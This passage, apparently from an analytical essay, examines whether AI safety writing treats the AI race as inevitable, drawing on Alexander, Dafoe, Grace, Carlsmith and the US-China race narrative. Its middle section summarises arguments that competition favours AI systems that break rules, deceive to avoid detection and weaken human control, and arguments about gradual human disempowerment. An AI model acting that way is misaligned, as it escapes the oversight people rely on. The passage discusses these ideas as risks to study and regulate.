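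AI Now thinks warnings of extinction have much the same effect. They make AI look all-powerful, which attracts attention and customers, and they encourage the idea of an arms race with China. They also reduce the policy debate to whether to go faster or slower. Sarah Myers West, a director of the institute, told Lovely that the warnings were "a play to take all the air out of the room" and prevent action on present harms.

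To support this, AI Now would need evidence that such talk changed decisions, but it mostly shows who stood to gain. Its best historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent a billion dollars amid promises of advanced AI and fears of Japanese dominance. Grand forecasts can clearly attract public money. But AI Now also wrote in 2025 that AI had no profitable uses yet, which made hype a natural explanation for the heavy investment. Now that Anthropic is profitable, investors have a simpler reason to keep investing. This doesn't undermine the argument about inevitability, which AI Now says holds whether or not the technology works, since people can choose to limit even a technology that works very well.

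Lovely collected evidence on both sides of the accusation about extinction warnings. Altman said Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get early funding and played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI, so at least one prominent warning did help create the companies now racing. The US government's 2023 executive order required safety test results only for models larger than almost any then in existence. That limit suited companies already selling products, and the researcher Deborah Raji suspects that they prefer to discuss abstract, distant harms.

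On the other side, Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk for a foundation that funds much of the field, called fear of extinction "a very anti-industry belief to have", since it implies that the law should restrict the companies very tightly. The heads of OpenAI and other leading laboratories signed a 2023 statement on extinction, but most of the nearly 700 signatories were academics, and no Meta executives and no employees of Amazon, Apple or IBM signed. Altman stopped mentioning extinction in some of his public answers as OpenAI became more successful, which would be odd if such talk were good for business. Even Chiang rejected the idea of a deliberate ploy, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have benefited from a distraction, was not worried about AI at all.

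To support the claim that nothing about AI is inevitable, Myers West cites facial recognition, which looked unstoppable in 2018 and which many places have since banned. The case shows that forecasts of inevitability can be wrong. But it is easier for a city to ban its police from using a system than for a government to stop the system's development everywhere.

### Extinction, and whether there is time

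The critics share an enemy more than a programme, as their views on extinction and their remedies show:

| Critic | On extinction from AI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carrigan | Calls the belief a "mythology" | Proposes none |
| Chiang | A sincere fear but not a real threat | Regulation, and companies that rethink how they pursue profit |
| Morozov | AGI may or may not prove a threat | Public spending on culture, education and their institutions |
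| AI Now | The warnings exaggerate AI's power and help the industry | Reject the present course of large-scale AI |
| Lovely | A real risk | Stop the attempt to replace human labour |
| Sanders and Schneier | Do not discuss it | Taxes, antitrust and wider corporate duties, without slowing AI |

Socialists disagree about ownership too. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to put half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. The article describes AI as a machine for moving income and power from workers to owners and calls for a movement against AI itself.

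These differences affect how much time there is for a remedy. The writer and lawyer Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, worries that AI will gradually erode democracy by concentrating capital, even if it works as intended. Legislators might have years to address that through tax and company law. Someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI within two or three years could accept everything the critics say about capitalism and still conclude that reforming it would take too long. Sanders and Schneier themselves ask whether society can make structural changes in time.

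Stopping the most dangerous work might be quicker than reforming the economy that funds it, and need not wait for that reform. Lovely's precedent is the Nuclear Freeze, a mass movement that he credits with reversing President Reagan's position on arms control. The movement began around 1980, and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles in 1987. Seven years may be soon enough to deal with the slow damage that Butterick describes, but Gan's three racing laboratories reach superhuman AI in 18 months.

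## Does predicting competitive pressure amount to accepting it?

Strategists concede most of what the critics say, and reply that someone can predict the effects of competition without approving of them. They agree that people made the rules under which AI companies compete. But a company that refuses to hurry still loses customers, money and staff to one that hurries, so the companies that hurry end up running the industry whatever anyone intended.

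In an invented example of such selection, careful and fast developers each start with half of a market. The fast ones grow by 50% a year and the careful ones by 20%. After ten years the fast developers have 90% of the market, although no developer has changed its methods. If the costs of a liability rule cut the fast developers' growth to 10% a year, the careful ones would instead have about 70% after ten years. Selection operates in both cases, but the rule changes which developers it favours. A selection argument therefore supports accepting the race only if nobody can change the rules.

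### Moloch and the rats

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known selection argument in AI safety, and Max Tegmark was borrowing from it when he blamed Moloch for the race. Alexander imagines rats on an island with so much food that they have time for art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. A group that gives up art to forage more then loses fewer of its young, and some generations later no rat makes art. He finds the same pattern in arms races and sweatshops. One competitor sacrifices something it values for an advantage, the others copy it, and they all end up worse off in the same relative positions.

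Alexander names four things that hold this process back. Resources may be plentiful. Physical limits may make cruelty unprofitable, as when exhausted workers produce less. Companies and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters. Finally, people can coordinate by making and enforcing agreements. He expects technology to weaken the first three. A company whose robots do all the work, for example, no longer has to offer conditions workers will accept.

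Alexander treats institutions within a single country as changeable. He writes that a government can easily stop fish farmers from polluting a lake they share. He is much less hopeful about the world as a whole. Officials compete for votes and donations, so they may have no incentive to write the rule that everyone needs, and a country that restrains itself still has to compete with countries that don't. He concludes that only a superintelligent AI with human values, too powerful for anyone to challenge, could end destructive competition for good, so his solution depends on that AI first winning a competition against any others.

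Alexander's mechanism works fully only when competition is so intense that anyone who holds on to a disadvantageous value is driven out. A few large laboratories, some of them profitable, do not face competition that intense, since a profitable company can spend more on safety and survive. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply, objects that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and suggests that assuming 95% selfishness instead would go most of the way towards letting niceness win. A little kindness will not last in a firm that it puts out of business, but it could still matter a great deal if it led customers to avoid reckless firms or voters to demand a rule.

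### Why Japan gave up guns and took them back

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the argument a historical basis. In a 2015 paper on technological determinism (roughly, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices do), he proposed that military and economic competition keeps societies on certain paths. Opponents of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replied in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

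Dafoe's theory applies to whole societies over long periods. A group can live as it likes for a while, but a way of life needs resources to last and spread, so it eventually has to survive economic competition and military threats. Researchers who study single inventions find people arguing and choosing, and Dafoe thinks they are right about what they see. He compares them to scientists who explain waves by the wind and thrown stones. Those scientists would be wrong to dismiss someone who noticed that the tides follow the Moon.

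His main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships to open the country to trade. He demonstrated his cannons and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. After 15 years of upheaval, Japan had a government determined to modernise. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan and a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom to fall behind.

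The case is evidence for both sides. Dafoe's argument requires that no authority stand above the competing countries and that at least one of them go ahead. It allows for institutions within a country to change, so it is consistent with Japan's rulers holding back a valuable weapon for two centuries. Even so, the time between one country's restraint and another's arrival may be long enough to be useful, and AI safety researchers would welcome even twenty years.

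Dafoe discusses the charge that this way of thinking "deprives citizens of agency". He replies that "a naive model of what's possible" poorly serves people trying to shape history, because they will put their effort where the system resists change. That is reasonable, provided that someone also looks for where change is feasible. Dafoe suggests that one opportunity comes just before a large investment in infrastructure, since changing course is harder once the money is spent. He also says that military competition has declined in modern times, which could weaken the selection pressure. His employer is in the AI race and would benefit if people thought the race hard to stop, but he developed the theory as a doctoral student, years before he joined.

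### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to AI systems themselves. Natural selection happens when individuals vary, their traits persist in later generations, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions. He predicts that companies will adapt their systems to different tasks and copy the ones that do well, and that a generation might last minutes instead of decades.

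Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has a few more options than the first, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, though they need not have bad motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AI systems that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

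The lawbreaking AI's advantage depends on the law. Say that an offence earns the company 10 and has a 20% chance of being caught. With a fine of 30, the offence is worth 10 − 6 = 4 on average. With a fine of 60, it is worth −2, and selection favours the honest AI. Hendrycks allows for this, since his unscrupulous AI risks getting caught only "if the fines do not exceed the profits". But if the AI deceives well enough to cut the chance to 5%, even the larger fine costs the company only 3 on average, so the offence is worth 7 and selection favours the lawbreaking AI again.

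The strength of selection also depends on the number of developers. Hendrycks tells an optimistic story in which one trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough to discourage competitors, which leaves selection little variation to act on. He considers this highly improbable and expects many companies to run their own versions, some with weaker limits than others. He predicts strong competitive pressure to persuade people to oppose it, and he asks for institutions that encourage cooperation and for limits on what AI systems want and may do. He says that these steps or others like them will be necessary.

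The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story about companies in a 2021 essay on multipolar failure, a disaster that comes from many AI systems interacting with none in charge. Companies automate their management one after another to keep up. In time they trade mostly with each other, too fast for people to follow, and use up resources that people need to live. Critch argues that stopping any one company would not help, because others would carry on the same process. That is true, but a law that applied to all companies would also apply to the replacements. Critch's argument therefore depends on legislators failing to regulate them all, which might well happen if legislators understood the automated economy as poorly as everyone else.

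In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues examine how AI changes institutions, so their argument does not treat institutions as fixed. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and people lose the means to make them respond. If this is right, reform becomes harder with every year of delay, so those who want it should start early.

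### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people hold back valuable technologies all the time, which should be rare if competition selects as strongly as these writers fear. She thought that people worried about extinction were applying a double standard, because they had spent years trying to design a perfectly good, godlike AI yet dismissed slowing AI down because it meant coordinating a lot of people. She had no firm view on whether anyone should slow AI research, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

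Her list of technologies that people have delayed or avoided for reasons of safety or ethics includes these:

- American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering have all advanced more slowly than they could have.
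- The first researchers to combine DNA from different organisms organised a moratorium, then followed guidelines that prohibited some experiments.
- Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although no explicit agreement between countries prevents it. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

Genetic modification is the hardest case for the selection argument, because Grace thinks it would make a country more competitive. On Dafoe's theory, one country should eventually adopt it and put pressure on the rest. It may be too early to tell whether this will happen, since modified children would take decades to grow up. An AI company can earn money from a better model within weeks, so the temptation to abandon restraint is much more immediate with AI.

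Grace only guesses that the technologies on her list are valuable, and she lists cases where restraint worked without counting those where it failed. But the historical record also undercounts successful restraint, because technologies that people abandoned early leave few traces.

She also considers it a bad mental habit to treat every force above zero as overwhelming. People with this habit think a regulation is worthless if it misses one dangerous project. In the growth example, a rule that cut the fast developers' growth from 50% to 30% would not reverse the selection, but after ten years they would have 69% of the market instead of 90%.

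### A race that a selfish player should refuse

Grace also doubts that AI developers are in an arms race. In her simple model of an arms race, two players each own goods worth 10 and can spend 1 on weapons. If only one player builds weapons, that player takes everything the other owns. Each player therefore does better by building weapons, whatever the other does.

She then adds a chance that everything is destroyed if anybody builds. With a 50% chance of destruction, the average payoffs are as follows, with Player 1's first:

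| | Player 2 holds back | Player 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| Player 1 builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A player who builds alone spends 1 and then has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 10, for an average loss of 1. If the other player holds back, a completely selfish player should therefore hold back too. If the other builds, a player loses 6 on average by building and 10 by holding back, so each player wants to do what the other does.

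The same reasoning works for any chance of destruction p. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, compared with 0 for holding back. Building against a builder is worth −1 − 10p, compared with −10. This gives three ranges:

- Below 45%, a player should build whatever the other does.
- Between 45% and 90%, it should do what the other does.
- Above 90%, it should hold back whatever the other does.

The first cutoff is high because Grace counts destruction as a loss of 10, no worse than losing everything to the other player. If a player counts it as a loss of 100, building alone is worth 9 − 110p, and the cutoff falls from 45% to about 8%. Like Gan, Grace cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. The upper cutoff stays at 90%, because once a rival is building, the player faces the same danger whether it builds or not. So if a government assumes its rival will never stop,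 how bad it thinks extinction would be doesn't affect its decision.

Restraint can be the better choice even when a rival is certain to race. Grace gives an example in which AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival does no safety work, and a player who also races wins half the time. A player who works only on safety never wins, but the rival benefits from half of that work.

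In Grace's model, if one side works on safety instead of racing and this halves the danger, the chance of doom or a mediocre future falls from 14% to 7%. The rival then always wins, and even with a safe AI it has a 5% chance of wasting the opportunity. But it would have won half the races anyway, so this adds only about 2.5 percentage points of risk, and working on safety is the better choice. The result depends on the rival using the other side's research, and Grace admits that her models probably aren't very good. She claims only that it is far from obvious that anyone should race.

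### The brakes and what they cost

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, developed this argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, because doing so lowers the risk and the country would rather lead the resulting world than follow.

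If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. If the country values a world it leads at 100 and extinction at 0, rushing alone is worth 50. Mutual restraint gives a 90% chance of a more evenly shared world, so it is better if the country values that world at more than about 56. If the country values a shared world at the average of its values for a world it leads and a world its rival leads, restraint is better unless it values the rival-led world at less than about 11.

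Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Carlsmith warns that the real situation may be worse, because a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever anyone else does and would not want an agreement to slow down.

He argues for restraint mainly because safety research takes time. He says that people who admit humanity might need to slow down to survive, but refuse to prepare for it, are in effect saying that if the need arises, "our plan is to die". He is more hopeful about regulation within a country than about restraint between countries, though still fairly pessimistic overall. A neutral national body could withhold permission until a company had shown that its next system was safe, as regulators do with aircraft and nuclear plants. That would stop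 a careful company from losing ground to a careless one at home.

Carlsmith also tries to estimate the harm of delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for at least the first few years. If the yearly gain later fell below that level, further delay would do more harm than good, so he objects to requiring proof of safety before any pause can end.

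His doubts mostly concern restraint between countries:

- **Algorithms keep improving.** Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. If automated research doubled the pace, it would need about 13 months.
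- **Inspectors need secrets.** To judge whether a system is safe, an international body might have to see how it works. Its staff could pass this on to a rival government, which might use it in a hidden project.
- **Enforcement concentrates power.** A single international project, or one country strong enough to impose a pause on the others, could abuse its position.
- **Democracies could lose their lead.** They might restrain themselves while authoritarian states caught up.

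He concludes that a large group of countries could probably hold back the most dangerous AI for a few years by controlling computing power, but a pause lasting decades would be much harder to enforce. He supports serious work on restraint but disagrees with advocates who would give up technical safety research to pursue it. That position suits his employer, Anthropic, which does such research, though the domestic licensing he favours would constrain the company far more than current law does.

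### Eight texts, three tests

The table applies the three tests from the opening section to the main writers discussed here and to three earlier texts. The costs are those of changing the competition and those of adapting to it.

| Text | Causes named? | Changeable? | Costs compared? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email to Musk (2015) | No | No, only who wins | No | Naturalizes |
| Alexander (2014) | Yes, incentives without enforced agreements | Within a country, but hardly between countries | Partly, order against tyranny | Naturalizes competition between countries |
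| Armstrong and colleagues (2013) | Partly, enmity and an unexplained prize | Yes, enmity and the number of teams | No | Describes |
| Dafoe, in 80,000 Hours (2025) | Yes, scarce resources and the threat of war | Partly, as military competition declines | No | Describes |
| Hendrycks (2023) | Partly, rivalry between companies and between militaries | Yes, through institutions and regulation | Only in general terms | Tries to change it |
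| Askell and colleagues (2019) | Yes, missing liability and poor information | Yes | Partly | Tries to change it |
| Grace (2022) | Partly, mistaken beliefs about the payoffs | Yes | Partly, in simple models | Tries to change it |
| Carlsmith (2026) | Partly, commercial and geopolitical incentives | Yes, most easily within a country | Yes | Tries to change it |

Alexander and Hendrycks describe almost the same mechanism, in which those who give up a value for an advantage displace those who keep it. Alexander looks to a superintelligence for rescue, while Hendrycks asks for institutions and regulation. The mechanism is therefore compatible with quite different strategies, and accepting the race also requires judging that nobody can change the rules in time. Altman made that judgement in his email without defending it. Dafoe's theory explains history and doesn't recommend a strategy for AI,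 so leaving out the downsides isn't a fault.

The choice of texts probably makes the field look better than it is. People who write long essays about competition are more likely to explain its causes than people who mention it in passing, and Grace and Carlsmith were included because they question the usual view. The clearest example of treating competition as a natural fact is a private email that became public through a lawsuit, and other founders' emails might look similar. Grace's account of her colleagues suggests that in 2022 people in AI safety often dismissed the idea of slowing down AI in conversation without examining it. The sample could also make the field look worse than it is, since it leaves out public appeals such as the 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier". A better test would draw a hundred strategy documents at random from safety organisations, laboratories and forums,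 and have two people score each one without knowing who wrote it.

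## Does talk of a race with China help to create one?

Alexander, Dafoe and Carlsmith all think a country can restrain its own companies more easily than rival countries can restrain one another. Someone who agrees may accept that Congress could slow every American laboratory, but still oppose it because they think China would carry on. Rivalry with China has become the most common reason for treating competition among American companies as fixed.

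In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) suggest that talk of an AI race may create the race it is meant to describe. They collect examples from American politics. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warned that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind everywhere.

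### From a belief to a race

The idea comes from the study of international relations, where "anarchy" means that no government stands above the states. Neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz hold that anarchy by itself makes states compete for power, because states that fail to look after themselves will not last. Dafoe's theory about Japan works in much the same way. In *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992), the political scientist Alexander Wendt replied that anarchy allows this competition but does not cause it. British missiles did not mean the same thing to Americans as Soviet missiles, although no government stood above Britain or the Soviet Union. In Wendt's view, states learn whom to fear from how they treat one another.

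He described a cycle in which one state acts, the other interprets the act and responds, and the response shapes what the first expects next. With AI, the cycle might go like this:

1. American officials come to believe that China is racing to build AGI.
2. They spend more on AI, restrict chip exports, encourage secrecy and drop safety rules that might slow American companies.
3. Chinese officials see these measures and conclude that the United States wants to dominate China.
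4. They increase their own spending and secrecy.
5. American officials take this as proof that they were right.

Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Each side's precautions look like threats to the other, and both end up less safe.

In Grace's arms-race game, a little suspicion is enough to start the cycle. If a player puts the chance that the other will build at q, then with Grace's payoffs for a 50% chance of destruction, building is worth −1 − 5q and holding back is worth −10q. Building is therefore the better choice once q is above 20%.

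Suppose two governments each put that chance at 10%, so both hold back. Lobbyists then persuade the first government that the figure is 25%, and it announces a huge AI project. The second government thinks a racing country would announce such a project 90% of the time, while any other country would do so 30% of the time for commercial reasons. Its estimate rises from 10% to 25%, and it starts a project too. The first government reasons the same way about that project and raises its estimate from 25% to 50%. The two governments are now racing, although neither was when the lobbyists warned of a race.

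The argument works only if the rival would otherwise have held back. Wendt conceded that a single aggressive state can force the rest to arm, since "one predator will best a hundred pacifists". But he added that the possibility of a predator does not make one likely. A state may also be aggressive because others have mistreated it, in which case better treatment might change it. He admitted that hostility is hard to undo once states are used to it.

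Wendt accused his opponents of reification. Quoting two sociologists, he defined this as treating human products as if they were something else, such as "facts of nature". Critics make almost exactly the same charge against AI safety when they accuse it of naturalization.

### The argument reaches AI

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University were the first to apply the argument fully to AI, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. Either could lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They wrote that the talk partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) agreed that the race makes precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh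 reality", but held that a race had in practice begun long before.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later became more sceptical. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He writes that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies. If he is right, American law could reach most of the companies in it.

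### Who promoted the story

The most detailed account of the story's origins is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which the AI policy publication Transformer released in May 2026. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, another researcher and Transformer's editor, so the two are not independent evidence.

Transformer dates American fears to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. Two years earlier, he had himself proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. One official later concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators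 that restricting American companies in areas such as facial recognition would make them fall behind Chinese ones.

People worried about AI safety also helped to spread the story. In October 2022 the Biden administration broadly restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Reporters traced much of the work behind these controls to officials who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote their 2013 race model.

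After OpenAI released ChatGPT, important members of the Biden administration became more concerned about AGI. More people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Axios reported that Biden's top officials privately described every move as "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, which Transformer names among the influences on Biden's officials. It also supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in 2024 that allied democracies build AI quickly while keeping important chips from their rivals. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,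 called for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China. He then started a hedge fund, which reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also its main funder and funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. This gives Transformer a reason to avoid criticizing the foundation, which makes its account of the foundation's role more credible. But grants do not show that the foundation told anyone what to think. CSET itself warned that the arms race story "obscures more than it reveals" and could lead great powers to neglect safety.

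Companies have invoked the race for different purposes. The table's first two columns draw on Transformer's reporting, and the third is inferred from each company's business.

| Who invoked the race | What they wanted | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Defence contracts |
| Anthropic's chief executive | Tighter limits on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |
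| Nvidia | Looser limits on chip exports | Sales in China |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests | Lower costs for AI companies it invests in |
| A group that Meta funded | Fewer state laws on AI | Freedom from those rules |
| OpenAI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules | Cheaper and faster growth |

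The AI Now Institute calls the newer uses of the story of a race with China "AI arms race 2.0". For years companies cited China mainly to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law and antitrust reforms. More recently, governments have also used the race to justify subsidies, direct investment and export controls. AI Now says this began under Biden, and notes that the limits on chip exports made Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". The companies' interests in the story therefore differed, although most wanted to build faster or with fewer rules.

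To measure how common this kind of talk was, CSET searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for descriptions of AI as a competition. Articles with such descriptions peaked as a share of all the AI articles in 2015, two years before China's plan. The count included articles about rivalry between companies, however, so it doesn't show that fear of China came before the plan. Most of the articles that described AI as a competition did so to explain events. The Americans who most often used the idea to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

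### Is China racing?

Chinese companies clearly compete with American ones, but many American arguments depend on the stronger claim that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI first in order to dominate the world. There is little public evidence for this claim. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI.

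The United States has far more AI resources than China. A United Nations panel found that it has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, while China has about 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, and Anthropic had raised about 70 times as much by October 2026.

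There is also evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in investment, and a Reuters report that the Chinese government told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns. By late 2026 the best openly released models were Chinese and only some months behind the leading American models.

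None of this settles what the Chinese government intends. A secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan. Low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips, caused partly by American export controls, rather than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have less capital and fewer advanced chips.

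Chinese developers can learn from American models, so strong Chinese models don't prove that there is a state-led race either. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It kept its methods largely secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. According to Arbel and Tokson, DeepSeek had mastered the approach four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models and train their own on them. The accusation comes from a competitor that has lobbied for chip controls. But if knowledge does spread this easily, American developers who race ahead also help their rivals catch up. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because factories and manufacturing skill are much harder to copy.

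The small gap between American and Chinese models is a problem for anyone who wants the United States to slow down alone. If American companies paused, Chinese ones might catch up within months, whatever their government wanted. But they might take longer than their record suggests, since they would have fewer new American advances to copy.

The American government has not consistently acted as if it were racing to AGI, either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and now lets Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined winning the race as getting the world to run on American technology, whereas Biden's officials had used the same race as a reason to keep chips out of China.

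### Competition without an arms race

Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, now directs a Cambridge University project on AI and geopolitics. In the project's essay collection, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), she argues that competition between nations over AI is inevitable, but that treating it as an arms race encourages nationalism, sidelines countries such as Britain and leaves less room to work together. She told the BCG Henderson Institute that "we're making it true by using the analogy" of an arms race.

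Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes Harding on how talk of a race helps to create one. Leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race with no known finish line have only one rule, "don’t slow down, and don’t help anyone else speed up". Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, writes in his essay that domestic pressures can lock states into such races as much as real security needs do.

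Wendt's theory helps to explain Harding's distinction. Wendt described one kind of system in which each state counts a rival's gain as its own loss, and another in which states are just as selfish but care mainly about how well they do themselves. Countries in the second kind could compete for customers and still share research on preventing accidents without first becoming friends, because each would gain from sharing it.

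Harding suggests the Space Race as a better comparison, because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a system of rules. But the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan uses the same comparison to argue that America must win. The Space Race also had a clear finish on the Moon, as Arbel and Tokson point out, whereas Harding thinks AI has no finish line.

### What would show that the words mattered

Talk of a race might cause the race, describe one already under way, or give officials a respectable reason for something they already wanted to do. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 can hardly have prompted the decision, although earlier fears about China may have.

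The Axios account of private conversations is better evidence about motives than public speeches. It suggests that Biden's officials believed in the race and acted on that belief, which are the first two steps of the cycle. It does not show that companies or safety researchers led them to believe in it, since China's 2017 plan alone was enough to alarm some readers.

Most evidence about China's response concerns American actions rather than talk of a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's reactions lead to harsher measures on both sides. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) likewise expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency in chips and software. But losing access to chips would give China a reason to make its own, however Americans described the policy.

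The closest thing to evidence about the effect of race talk is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. That is one person's impression of a policy debate, and it doesn't show that anyone in China changed a budget or research programme.

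Stronger evidence would have to separate talk from action:

- **Chinese records.** Minutes or interviews might show officials citing American speeches, rather than chip controls, when they decided to pursue AGI.
- **Changes in American policy.** Since 2025, Washington has kept talking about a race while loosening chip controls. If Chinese officials respond mainly to the talk, they should be moving money and computers towards AGI. If they respond mainly to the controls, their push for self-sufficiency should weaken, though a country that has once lost its supply may want its own factories anyway.
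- **Experiments.** Researchers could show legislative staff the same AI safety bill with and without a warning about China, and compare how many support it. This would test the effect on American policy but not on China's.

CSET counted words, and Transformer documented who used them and what those people wanted, but neither measured the effect of the words. The writers who warn of a self-fulfilling race describe that effect only as possible. Rendall and colleagues say that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story takes hold, and Arbel and Tokson write that policymakers "might unwittingly construct" the threat. The opposite view, that China will race whatever Americans say or do, is also a prediction about decisions that Chinese officials may not yet have made. A strategist who uses it as a reason not to regulate American companies needs evidence about those officials, whose published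 plans are mostly evidence against it.

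## Can policy choose which kinds of AI are developed?

A rule that slowed every laboratory equally would leave them all working towards the same kind of AI, but governments could also try to change what laboratories compete to build. Climate economists have made a similar shift. As David Hémous (2024) explains in the lecture *Green Innovation*, early economic models of climate change took technological progress as given, so the main question for policy was often how high to set the price of carbon. Evidence then built up that innovation responds to policy, and economists began to model which technologies people choose to invent.

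### What makes an invention pay

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, set out the basic theory in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). Suppose that inventors can design machines either for skilled workers or for unskilled ones. There are Z skilled workers and L unskilled workers, and the goods they make sell at prices p_Z and p_L. The profit from inventing for skilled workers, divided by the profit from inventing for unskilled workers, is

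(p_Z / p_L)^(1/β) × (Z / L),

where β is the share of each good's value that goes to workers rather than machines.

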